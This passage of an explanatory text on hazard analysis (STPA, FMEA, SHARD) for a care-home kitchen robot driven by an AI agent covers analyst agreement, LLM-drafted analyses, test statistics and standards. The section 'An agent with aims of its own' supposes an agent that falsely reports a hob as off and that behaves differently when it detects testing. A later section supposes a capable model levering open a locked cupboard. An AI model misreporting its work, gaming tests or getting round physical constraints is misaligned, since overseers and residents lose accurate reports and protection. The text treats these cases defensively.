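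The researchers estimated that the two analyses took about the same time, but they didn't measure it precisely. They conclude that the methods gave similar results and complemented each other. Because only one person applied each method, the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the person. The researcher who did the STPA also drew up the first version of the matches.

### How to count a hazard

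Comparing the total number of entries from each method can mislead, because analysts can write the same content as a long list or a short one, and the longer list scores higher. For example, two FMEA entries matched a single STPA entry.

The context table for switching on the kitchen robot's hob had seven unsafe rows. One analyst could report each row as a separate UCA. Another could cover the same seven rows with three UCAs: switching on a ring with no pan on it, with something flammable on it, or with nobody attending. Suppose a second team uses FMEA and lists five different dangers for the same command. By Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's measure, STPA would score 7 out of 12 (58 per cent) with the longer list and 3 out of 8 (38 per cent) with the shorter one. Whether STPA scored higher or lower than FMEA would depend only on how the analyst grouped the rows.

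The short version may well be better, because a programmer is more likely to implement three rules correctly than seven. A fair comparison would therefore need someone to match the lists by content, without knowing which method produced each, and to decide in advance how specific an entry should be. That person would still have to make judgement calls. If one list has "a towel on the ring" and the other has "something flammable on the ring", the second entry covers the first, but only the first would remind an engineer to test with a towel.

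### Would two analysts agree?

If two teams applied STPA to the same kitchen robot and listed very different hazards, the household would have reason to doubt either list, even if both teams had followed the steps carefully. Comparisons between methods would also be hard to interpret, because results can differ as much between analysts as between methods.

Sulaman and colleagues cite Redmill, a writer on risk analysis, who thinks two risk analysts starting with the same information are highly likely to get different results. Their own study fits this view, as only 11 of its 30 hazards (37 per cent) were on both analysts' lists. But the two analysts used different methods, so the low overlap reflects differences between the methods as well as between the analysts.

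Four analysts, two using STPA and two using FMEA, would be enough for a first attempt at separating the effect of the method from that of the analyst. If the two STPA lists overlapped by 80 per cent, but an STPA list and an FMEA list overlapped by only 37 per cent, the method would matter a great deal. If the two STPA lists also overlapped by only 37 per cent, the choice of analyst would matter about as much as the choice of method, and the home might do better to hire a second analyst than to debate the method.

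An overlap between two lists also allows a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The FMEA turned up 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, which is half. If it also turned up half of all the hazards there were, then its 19 were half of the total:

total = 22 × 19 / 11 = 38

Together, the two lists contain 30 hazards, so about 8 would be on neither. The estimate assumes that the two searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. In practice, both analysts probably found the obvious hazards, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance and the estimate too low. The estimate is still a useful warning to a team that has two lists and feels sure nothing is missing.

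### A robot that supports patients

The comparisons so far concern cars, trains and aircraft. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) covers the analysis of a robot that touches vulnerable people, as the kitchen robot sometimes does. Patients have to hold awkward positions during a breast X-ray, and some, including many wheelchair users, lack the upper-body strength to do so. Staff can't hold them because of the radiation. MammoBot, a research prototype, supports the patient's arms from below with two arms of its own. It tracks her posture with heat sensors instead of ordinary cameras, to protect her privacy, and measures the force it applies at each wrist.

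The researchers first worked out the procedure with radiographers, roboticists and people who have spinal injuries. It has eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient. They then used SHARD to analyze hazards from technical and procedural faults, and STPA to analyze hazards from the actions of the radiographer and the patient. SHARD adapts HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which a team considers deviations from the intended operation.

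In SHARD, analysts apply five guide words to each step in the procedure. The arms might fail to move (omission), move without a command (commission), move too early or too late, or move with the wrong speed or angle (value). These prompts are close to the four types of UCA. The main difference is that STPA has a type for commands that stop too soon or last too long, for which SHARD has no guide word. Because the prompts are so similar, differences between the results probably depend more on what analysts apply them to, which is steps in a procedure for SHARD and commands from a controller for STPA.

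The STPA produced 35 unsafe control actions, of which Stefanakos and colleagues rate 19 as high hazards, 14 as medium, 1 as low and 1 as an annoyance. For example, the radiographer might approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins, or trigger the X-ray before the patient is steady. The patient might move before the robot arms have returned to rest, or fail to say that she is in pain. The riskiest stages for human error were finding out the patient's posture and moving the robot arms, while starting the system had far fewer errors.

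They also list seven common user errors that could occur at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much. Some of these are causes rather than actions. For example, unclear feedback from the system would belong in a loss scenario under the Handbook's procedure.

The team had 19 requirements for the robot before the analysis. It changed all 19 and added 8 more:

| | SHARD only | Both methods | STPA only |
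|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements changed | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Requirements added | 3 | 2 | 3 |

This table is not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the researchers excluded different parts of the system from each analysis. For the same reason, it only weakly supports their claim that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. The paper's main finding, that many hazards come from bad timing and misunderstanding rather than broken parts, has a similar weakness. An STPA of human actions can't include broken parts, and the SHARD table contains many blocked cameras, calibration errors and lost messages.

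Where the two methods overlapped, their results often agreed. Both led the team to the case where someone takes the X-ray before the patient is steady. The resulting requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, she has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed.

Using SHARD, the team also found several ways a stop request could fail. Speech recognition might miss it, an overloaded system might pass it on too slowly, or it might reach only some of the motors. The kitchen robot has nearly the same problem when `stop` waits behind another tool call. That problem was found using Thomas's scenario for the command path, but a careful team could have found it with either method.

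### A requirement that may add a hazard

Two of MammoBot's requirements are meant to be gentle on the patient but could put her at risk. The robot must move into a posture with low force and low rigidity after any fault or interruption, and it must automatically become less rigid when it detects that the patient is uncomfortable. If she is still leaning on the robot when it releases her, she could lose her balance, a case with a high hazard rating in the SHARD table.

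These may conflict, depending on how much weight the arms can bear when they are less rigid. The designers may have a posture in mind that supports the patient. But a patient with little strength in her upper body may well be leaning on the arms when she shows discomfort. In STPA terms, the UCA would be "The robot reduces its rigidity when the patient is relying on it for support". The analysts wouldn't have recorded this UCA, because they had limited their STPA to commands from people.

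Thomas's context tables are good at finding such cases. If the table included the condition "the patient is leaning on the arms", it would show that softening the arms and keeping them stiff can both be hazardous. The designers would then have to look for a third option, such as calling the radiographer while the arms hold their position. The same question arose when the kitchen robot stopped with a kettle in its hand.

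The severity scale also includes only one non-physical harm, annoyance. The paper acknowledges that distress and loss of dignity can be much worse and says they should be added. If the analysis had started with a list of losses that included dignity (L-4 here), it would have covered these harms earlier.

Stefanakos and colleagues worked from expert opinion and a model of the procedure, without a robot in clinical use. They present the new requirements as a starting point for testing and don't claim to have shown that the robot is safe. Nobody knows yet what will go wrong, so the hazards they missed can't be counted.

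### How much of this carries over to an AI agent

MammoBot also differs from the kitchen robot in how it receives its orders. Its procedure has eight fixed stages, and the radiographer approves each planned movement before the arms carry it out. It doesn't take open-ended commands like "tidy the counter", and a note on the wall can't change what it does. The drone in the RL-STPA study has a learned controller, but it responds to sensor readings and doesn't interpret requests. Both studies are therefore more useful for analysing the lower part of the kitchen robot's control structure than for analysing the agent.

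Studies of AI systems without a body have the opposite gap, since they leave out the robot. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cover the kind of agent that commands the kitchen robot, including the people and companies above it. Unlike a coding agent, though, a robot holding boiling water can't be interrupted by closing a program. An analyst could combine the upper part of the diagram from these studies with the lower part from the robot studies, but would still have to work out what happens between them, for instance when an agent misreads a scene and sends a tool call that looks correct.

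A completed analysis shows that people can carry out the steps on a new kind of system, but showing that the steps found more than another method would have requires using that method on the same system. The results from Stuttgart and from the collision avoidance system are only a rough guide for a robot like the one in the kitchen, because all four systems had commands with fixed meanings.

### Adding a parts list to the kitchen robot's analysis

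Even so, the eight hazards missing from the STPA list for the car are a good reason to check the kitchen robot's components as well. For example, an FMEA analyst would ask what happens if the gripper loses power. If it springs open, the robot drops whatever it is holding, such as a kettle (H-2.2). If it locks shut, the robot might be holding a resident's walking frame (H-3), which nobody could remove without a tool.

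An STPA analyst could reach the same point in step 4 by considering the scenario in which the gripper receives the right command but does the wrong thing. They would need a UCA or a safe command to start from, though, and would have to remember power cuts. Someone working from a parts list starts with the gripper. The question is also hard to answer because each way of failing is dangerous with a different object, and it is better to find that out before ordering the part.

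The parts list is of little help in analysing the agent itself. No part fails in the cases of the towel on the ring, the late command and the resident who says that the hob is clear. An FMEA entry such as "language model gives wrong output" would be true, but designers would learn almost nothing from it about when this happens or what to do about it.

FMEA also offers a ranking, which STPA lacks. A score out of 125 can help a team with dozens of scenarios decide where to start, but Sulaman and colleagues warn that it can mislead. The attacker who imitates a sensor scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, because the analyst gave the attack a probability of 0.01 per cent. A probability makes sense for a part that wears out, but an attacker chooses when to act. The same objection applies to misleading text in front of the kitchen robot's camera. It would be better to rank those scenarios by how bad the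 result could be and how easily someone could cause it.

### When a language model drafts the lists

A language model that drafts an STPA, as in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, can produce many scenarios. If it wrote one UCA in each of the 28 cells for the kitchen robot's agent, and one scenario per UCA for each of Thomas's four classes, it would write 112 scenarios. That total depends only on the number of cells and classes, so it doesn't show whether the scenarios are good. Some of the 28 cells should be empty. For example, a `set_hob` command has no duration, so a model that fills every cell has to invent a UCA about its duration.

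A useful test therefore measures both how many of the real dangers the draft includes and how many of its entries are worth keeping. Sulaman and colleagues similarly define an effective method as one that leads to many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones. The second measurement matters more for a language model than for a person, because a model can keep generating scenarios long after a person would tire of inventing them.

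The result also depends heavily on the standard used to judge the output. Suppose experts write 40 scenarios for the kitchen robot on their own, and the model drafts 112. Of the model's scenarios, 30 match the experts', 22 are ones the experts missed but accept when they see them, and 60 are wrong or trivial.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the experts' own list that the draft includes | 30 / 40 = 75% |
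| Share of all 62 accepted scenarios that the draft includes | 52 / 62 = 84% |
| Share of all 62 accepted scenarios that the experts wrote themselves | 40 / 62 = 65% |
| Share of the draft worth keeping | 52 / 112 = 46% |

A company selling the software could accurately report that the model scored 84 per cent to the experts' 65, while a critic could just as accurately report that it missed a quarter of what the experts knew and that more than half of its output was useless. What would matter most to the home is that neither list was enough. The experts would also spend 5 hours reading the 60 bad entries, at five minutes each.

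The experts should also write their own list of scenarios before they read the model's draft. If they read the draft first, they may stop looking once they have corrected it and miss the 10 scenarios that only they found.

If the same language model drafts the analysis and then commands the robot, it could fail to avoid a danger it doesn't recognise and also leave that danger out of the list meant to constrain it. The refusal tests suggest that this may be less of a problem than it sounds, because models that went ahead with dangerous tasks on a robot had mostly recognised the danger when asked in text, and an STPA is also drafted in text. A model could still miss a danger in both settings, so a checklist written by people, or at least by a different model, would be a sensible precaution.

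The most convincing test would follow the example that Leveson and Thomas mention, in which analysts study a system without knowing that it has had an accident. Their findings can then be judged against the accident, a standard that neither side wrote. A well-known accident would be unsuitable for testing a language model, because the model could recall the cause instead of working it out. The Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal, for example, is described in many textbooks. Researchers would need unpublished accidents or near misses, which the companies that run robots have but seldom share.

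## What a finished analysis does and does not establish

Suppose the team has finished its STPA of the kitchen robot and the maker has built in the constraints. The company that runs the home now wants to know whether the robot is acceptably safe. To get from the analysis to a yes, someone has to defend five premises:

1. The losses and the system boundary are right.
2. The control structure shows every path that commands and feedback can take.
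3. The unsafe control actions cover every situation that matters.
4. The loss scenarios cover the causes.
5. The maker has implemented the constraints, and they hold in use.

As an illustration, if a team were 95 per cent sure of each of the five premises, and its doubts were independent, it would be only about 77 per cent sure (0.95⁵) that all five were true.

Leveson and Thomas distrust arguments of this kind when a company writes them after the design is finished. Their Handbook describes organisations that produce long "safety cases" that have little effect on the product, and others that try to show a system is acceptably safe when they should be looking for ways it might not be. The premises are therefore most useful to someone trying to disprove them.

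### Testing the premises on the kitchen robot

The list of hazards has two known gaps, the frightened resident and the broken vase. A real team could fill them, but it couldn't use the later steps of STPA to look for others, because those steps start from the list. Instead, it would need to ask residents, families and care staff to read the list, and compare it with accident and complaint records from similar homes.

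The red tray has also moved the boundary, since the care staff's training and shift changes now affect whether SC-3 holds.

The control structure leaves out the company that runs the home. A manager there decides how many staff are on duty, who learns to use the robot and whether the robot stays in service. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found a similar gap in the published safety frameworks of AI companies, which named someone who could widen the use of a model but nobody who could restrict it. The paper notes that such a person may exist without appearing in a public document. In the kitchen, the maker can give the agent an eighth tool, but no controller in the diagram is responsible for withdrawing the robot after a near miss.

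To test the diagram, engineers have to compare it with the installed robot. They could list every account that can send a tool call, spend a week recording everything that enters the context window, and watch what the staff actually do. They might find a technician's laptop that can drive the base, or a test account that nobody closed.

The four types of unsafe control action cover every way a command can be unsafe, but the analysis can still miss a context, as it did with the empty pan. The best additional evidence would come from a supervised trial in which a person stays beside the robot and someone records the circumstances of each command.

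The premise about causes is hardest to support for the agent, because analysts can't read its reasons and can test only the causes they suspect. Some constraints, such as using an induction hob, work whatever the cause, so a team that doubts its list of scenarios should prefer them.

Engineers can check many of the constraints directly. They can cut the hob's wireless link for 40 seconds and see whether the late command still gets through, or send `stop` in the middle of a `pick`. For an instruction in the prompt, they can only count how often the agent follows it. Even a constraint that passes every test may stop holding when a brake wears or the staff change their routine.

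The argument also lacks a premise about how much risk is worth taking, which the word "acceptably" requires. Some risk will remain even if all five premises are true. STPA doesn't compare the robot with having no robot, so the residents and the people responsible for them have to weigh that risk against the alternative, which may be a resident with shaking hands lifting the kettle herself.

### Requirements without a probability

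A finished STPA gives the team requirements and a reason for each one. Suppose the rule that stops the robot from pouring vinegar into a bucket labelled "bleach" interrupts the cleaning, and an engineer wants to remove it. She can trace the rule to an unsafe control action, then to toxic gas (H-2.4), and then to injury or death (L-1). Leveson and Thomas point out that a team can also use these links to rank its results by the associated losses.

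The analysis doesn't give the probability that anyone will be hurt, a figure engineers in other fields often work to. Leveson and Thomas quote a requirement from ARP 4761, an SAE guideline for aircraft, that the loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected take-off should happen fewer than 5 times in 10 million flights. They think that this requirement was reasonable when brakes consisted almost entirely of hardware with known failure rates, but that nobody can ensure a system full of software meets it.

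Leveson explains why in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019). Engineers can measure how often hardware fails because it wears out at random, but software is pure design and doesn't wear out. Most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, as the one at the English reactor did. Past records help little, because people build new systems to differ from old ones and then change how they use them. People are also poor judges of likelihood and tend to assume that an event won't happen if they can't easily think of a cause.

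Leveson's examples come from US defence projects. The official risk assessment for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of flight information on the pilots' displays as catastrophic but improbable, on the grounds that the hardware had backups and the developers had been rigorous. An STPA found realistic ways for this to happen, and for every other failure the assessment had rated improbable. In another project, a naval vessel went into service on the basis of its official assessment, while an STPA of its positioning system went unused. Within two months the vessel hit a nuclear submarine, in a way that Leveson says sounds like one of the STPA scenarios.

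She calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from her own group's work. It shows that some official estimates were poor and that the people who made them had left out software requirements and crew behaviour, but it doesn't show that every estimate must be poor.

An AI agent also differs from the software she had in mind because its choices can vary between runs, so engineers can put the same towel on the same ring 100 times and count how often the agent heats it. Senczyszyn and colleagues include this kind of estimate in their version of STPA for learned controllers. Their drone got past a tree in medium wind in 11 of 20 flights, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 32 to 77 per cent for its true success rate in that wind. Even 77 per cent would be too low to let the drone fly.

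### What twenty clean trials show

Counting failures is much less informative when they are rare. In the RoboHarm test, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to stab the doll in 20 of 20 trials. By the earlier formula for clean runs, that result rules out only failure rates above 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If Fable had obeyed once, the limit would have been about 22 per cent.

Lower limits need many more trials:

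| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with them |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 6 million | 0.00005% |

The last row matches the figure for aircraft brakes. At one minute per trial, it would take more than 11 years of continuous testing.

The limit also applies only to the scene and wording in the test, and Fable refused none of the other four tasks.

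To get from a test result to a risk in the home, engineers also need to know how often the dangerous situation arises:

chance of an unsafe command = chance of the situation × chance of the unsafe command in that situation

Suppose the agent switches on a ring six times a day, or 2,190 times a year, and a towel is lying on the ring on 1 in 200 of those occasions. If the agent passed 20 towel trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be 14 per cent, which would mean

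2,190 × (1 / 200) × 0.14 = 1.5

heated towels a year in one kitchen. The trials supply only the 14 per cent. The 1 in 200 has to come from watching kitchens, and it may change in winter, when people dry more things indoors. For a situation that nobody has listed, the engineers have neither number.

Counting failures is therefore a good way to compare two models or prompts, and to reject one that fails often. It can't produce a trustworthy figure for the whole robot, because that figure would leave out every situation missing from the list. On this point Leveson's objection still holds, although her argument about wear doesn't apply to a language model.

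She proposes that teams replace likelihood with the strength of the controls available against a hazard. For a ring switched on with nothing on it, an induction hob would rate as strong, a pan sensor as somewhat weaker and a sentence in the prompt as weak. Designers can make this comparison before there is anything to test. The home would still have no estimate of how many accidents to expect, and two engineers could disagree about what counts as strong.

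### Knowing when to stop

STPA has no rule for deciding when an analysis is finished, which is a fair criticism of it. The team can confirm that it has considered all four types of unsafe control action for each of the seven tool calls, and all four classes of scenario for each unsafe control action. But it can't confirm that it has considered every context in which a call could be unsafe, because nobody can prove that a list of conditions is complete.

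Senczyszyn and colleagues stop repeating their cycle when the controller meets all the safety criteria. The rule is clear but depends on the criteria, and the researchers counted flights as successes even when the drone came closer to the tree than their own limit allowed.

A supervised trial can provide a partial answer. Statisticians use a method called the Good–Turing estimate to work out how likely the next observation is to be of a kind they haven't seen before. They divide the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose the staff record the circumstances of 500 uses of the hob, and 10 combinations appear only once:

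10 / 500 = 2 per cent

About one use in 50 would then involve a combination not yet in the record. At six uses a day, that is about one every eight days, which is a good reason to keep someone beside the robot for longer. The estimate covers only differences that the staff write down, so an empty pan will never count as new if nobody records whether the pan is empty.

Critics also object that the result depends on who does the analysis, as the comparison of two analysts' lists for one car suggested. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* accepts that other analysts working from the same sources would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. It argues that this is normal for qualitative methods, which record each judgement so that others can challenge it. That is a fair reply as long as somebody reviews the record. Otherwise, omissions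 such as the resident's tablets, which both analysts forgot, will remain.

### How bad is the worst case?

Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, so it might seem that no useful command is safe. For example, `go_to` might never be safe, because someone could always trip and fall against the robot.

An unsafe control action has to include the context that makes it unsafe. Driving across an empty kitchen is not an unsafe control action just because a person could walk in, so the simplest version of this objection fails.

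However, the designers still have to decide how bad the worst case is. The earlier calculation assumed that a person in a hurry walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the safety controller then needed a gap of 1.345 metres. A visiting grandchild might run at 5 metres per second:

5 × 0.7 + 0.225 = 3.725 metres

In a kitchen 4 metres long, the robot could hardly ever drive at full speed with the child in the room. If the designers stay with 1.6 metres per second, they have decided that running children are too rare to design for, or that someone else will keep them out. Either decision may be reasonable, but the first is a judgement about likelihood, and STPA gives no probabilities. The team should record that judgement and the reason for it, because people in the home may know that grandchildren visit every Sunday.

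Leveson also acknowledges that when the consequences of an event are uncertain, assuming the worst leads to a high severity rating for every event, while assuming the expected outcome may be too optimistic. If a team rates every event as severe, the ratings don't help it decide what to fix first.

### An agent with aims of its own

In the control loop model, a controller's mistakes come from bad information or a bad rule. An AI agent might instead pursue an aim that its designers didn't intend. For example, training could make a model tend to seek to have tasks marked as complete, so that it reports the ring as off without checking.

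Most of the analysis doesn't depend on the agent's motives. Leaving a ring on with no pan is unsafe whether the agent forgot, misunderstood or had something to gain. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also ask, for each scenario, how an adversary could fake, alter, block or intercept the command or the feedback. The kitchen robot's analysts can ask the same question with the agent as the adversary.

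The analysis shows a weakness in the control structure. The remote operator's feedback includes the agent's own log, so an agent that misreports the hob's heat setting also misleads the person who is supposed to correct it. The skill software has the true setting, so it should write that part of the log.

The tests are more vulnerable than the analysis, because the limit of 14 per cent assumes that the agent behaves in the kitchen as it did in the trials. If a model can tell that it is in a test kitchen and acts differently there, even 3,000 clean trials could be misleading. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges a similar limitation in another method it uses, which assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions and not working against their controls. A team that takes this possibility seriously would rely on constraints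 the agent can't influence, such as the safety controller or a locked cupboard.

### When the model, prompt or tools change

The analysis describes one version of the robot. After a change, the links between results help the team find the parts it has to redo:

| Change | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|
| New model | All tests of the agent, its reaction time, the scenarios about its choices, and any alarm limits set for the old model |
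| New prompt | The agent's responsibilities and the tests of its behaviour, including behaviour that the new wording doesn't mention |
| New tool | The control structure, the four types of unsafe control action for that tool, and the scenarios for any new text it returns |
| New kitchen | The contexts, the stopping distances and the list of who can give commands |

Replacing the model leaves most of the unsafe control actions unchanged, because they describe the kitchen rather than the model. But the test results apply only to the old model, so if it passed 3,000 trials, none of those count toward the new one.

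*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes how switching to a new model can suddenly create a gap in monitoring. The people or programs monitoring an agent have learned what is normal for the old model, so they may miss the new one's mistakes or raise alarms about harmless behavior. The paper lists a mismatch between safeguards and the current model's abilities as a hazard in itself.

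This can happen even when the new model is better. Suppose the household keeps its bleach in a cupboard that the robot can't open because the gripper doesn't fit the handle. A more capable model might lever the door open with a wooden spoon. The constraint would no longer hold, even though the arm, the tools and the cupboard hadn't changed. Engineers should therefore also retest the physical constraints with each new model, at least those that depend on what the robot is able to do.

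### Watching the assumptions

Some changes happen without an update. Leveson and Thomas recommend that a team write down the assumptions behind its safety decisions and watch for signs that an assumption is weakening. They call these signs leading indicators. They adapted the idea from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s.

In one reported case, a chemical company judged a catalyst to be inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and it contributed to explosions at two of the company's plants. Engineers designing another plant still assumed it was inert and left it out of their risk assessment. That plant later had a serious accident involving the same catalyst. An indicator attached to the original assumption would have prompted a review after the first explosion.

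Assumptions about people can fail in the same way. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, although they carried equipment to warn the pilots and tell them to climb or descend. The wider system's designers had assumed that two controllers would be on duty, and that airlines would train pilots to follow the equipment if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. By that night, neither assumption had been true for some time. Leveson and Thomas think that anyone who had checked these assumptions would have seen the protection weakening before the collision.

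For each indicator, they want the team to record the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it turns out to be false. For the kitchen robot, the record could begin like this:

| Assumption | Check | When | Action if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base brakes at 1 metre per second squared | Measure the stopping distance | Weekly, and after any repair | Lower the speed limit |
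| The agent decides every 6 seconds | Time its calls in the log | Continuously | Hand over to the operator |
| Staff put tablets in the red tray | Look at the tables before the robot clears them | Random days, and when new staff start | Stop table-clearing until staff have had training |
| The operator reads a request before she approves it | Compare her answer time with the time needed to read it | Monthly | Cut the number of requests |

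The arrival of new staff is what Leveson and Thomas call a signpost, an event that triggers a check. Signposts keep the work manageable because nobody has to check every assumption all the time. Leveson and Thomas also advise teams to agree beforehand on how to respond, since people under pressure tend to explain away bad signs. The person who checks may need to be independent of the person whose schedule would be delayed.

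Leveson and Thomas want a full review of the safety process whenever a listed hazard occurs, even if nobody is hurt. A stove ring that burns with nothing on it is a fault to repair, but it also means that the team overlooked something or that a constraint failed.

Single indicators can miss a slow decline that affects several controls at once. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes how this could happen at an AI company. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, exceptions to the permissions pile up, and reviewers get more work but no more time. Each change makes sense alone, but they all respond to the same pressures and together reduce safety. The paper analysed public documents, so it identifies this pattern as plausible but hasn't shown that it occurs. In the home, the maker might let more tool calls through without approval because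 the operator is tired of requests, while the staff stop checking the trays because nothing has gone wrong. Someone should review the whole table of indicators a few times a year.

### What standards and law require

A finished STPA doesn't prove that a maker has met its legal duties. The 2025 SAE standard for STPA and SAE J3187, a recommended practice for the method, are voluntary unless a customer, contract or regulator requires them.

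Under ISO 12100, the general machinery standard, a risk assessment combines the severity of a possible injury with its probability. ISO 10218 builds on that standard for industrial robots, but the kitchen robot is closer to the personal care robots covered by ISO 13482. The EU's Machinery Regulation also requires makers to consider both severity and probability, and lets them choose the method. STPA can identify the hazards and many of the protective measures for such an assessment, but the maker has to estimate the probability separately, which is difficult.

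That estimate can change the risk rating under the US military's standard MIL-STD-882E. In the table that Leveson reproduces, a catastrophic event is rated "high" risk if it is frequent, probable or occasional, "serious" if it is remote, and "medium" if it is improbable. A team that wrongly calls an event improbable can therefore lower its rating by two levels without changing the design. Leveson suggests that teams keep the table but use it to rate hazards instead of the failures of single parts, and use STPA scenarios to inform the ratings. The kitchen robot's maker could do the same in its ISO 12100 assessment.

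AI laws address the problem through the model. The EU's AI Act requires a risk management process for systems it classes as high-risk but does not prescribe STPA. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the code of practice under that Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. The paper found no established risk management standard for general-purpose AI to compare its results with.

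It also argues that such documents can show that a control exists but not that it still works. It recommends that developers report figures such as the time between an alarm and someone's response, publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. AI regulation doesn't generally require this. A care home could use its contract to require the robot's maker to report stopping distances, the operator's response times and every time a ring burned with nothing on it.
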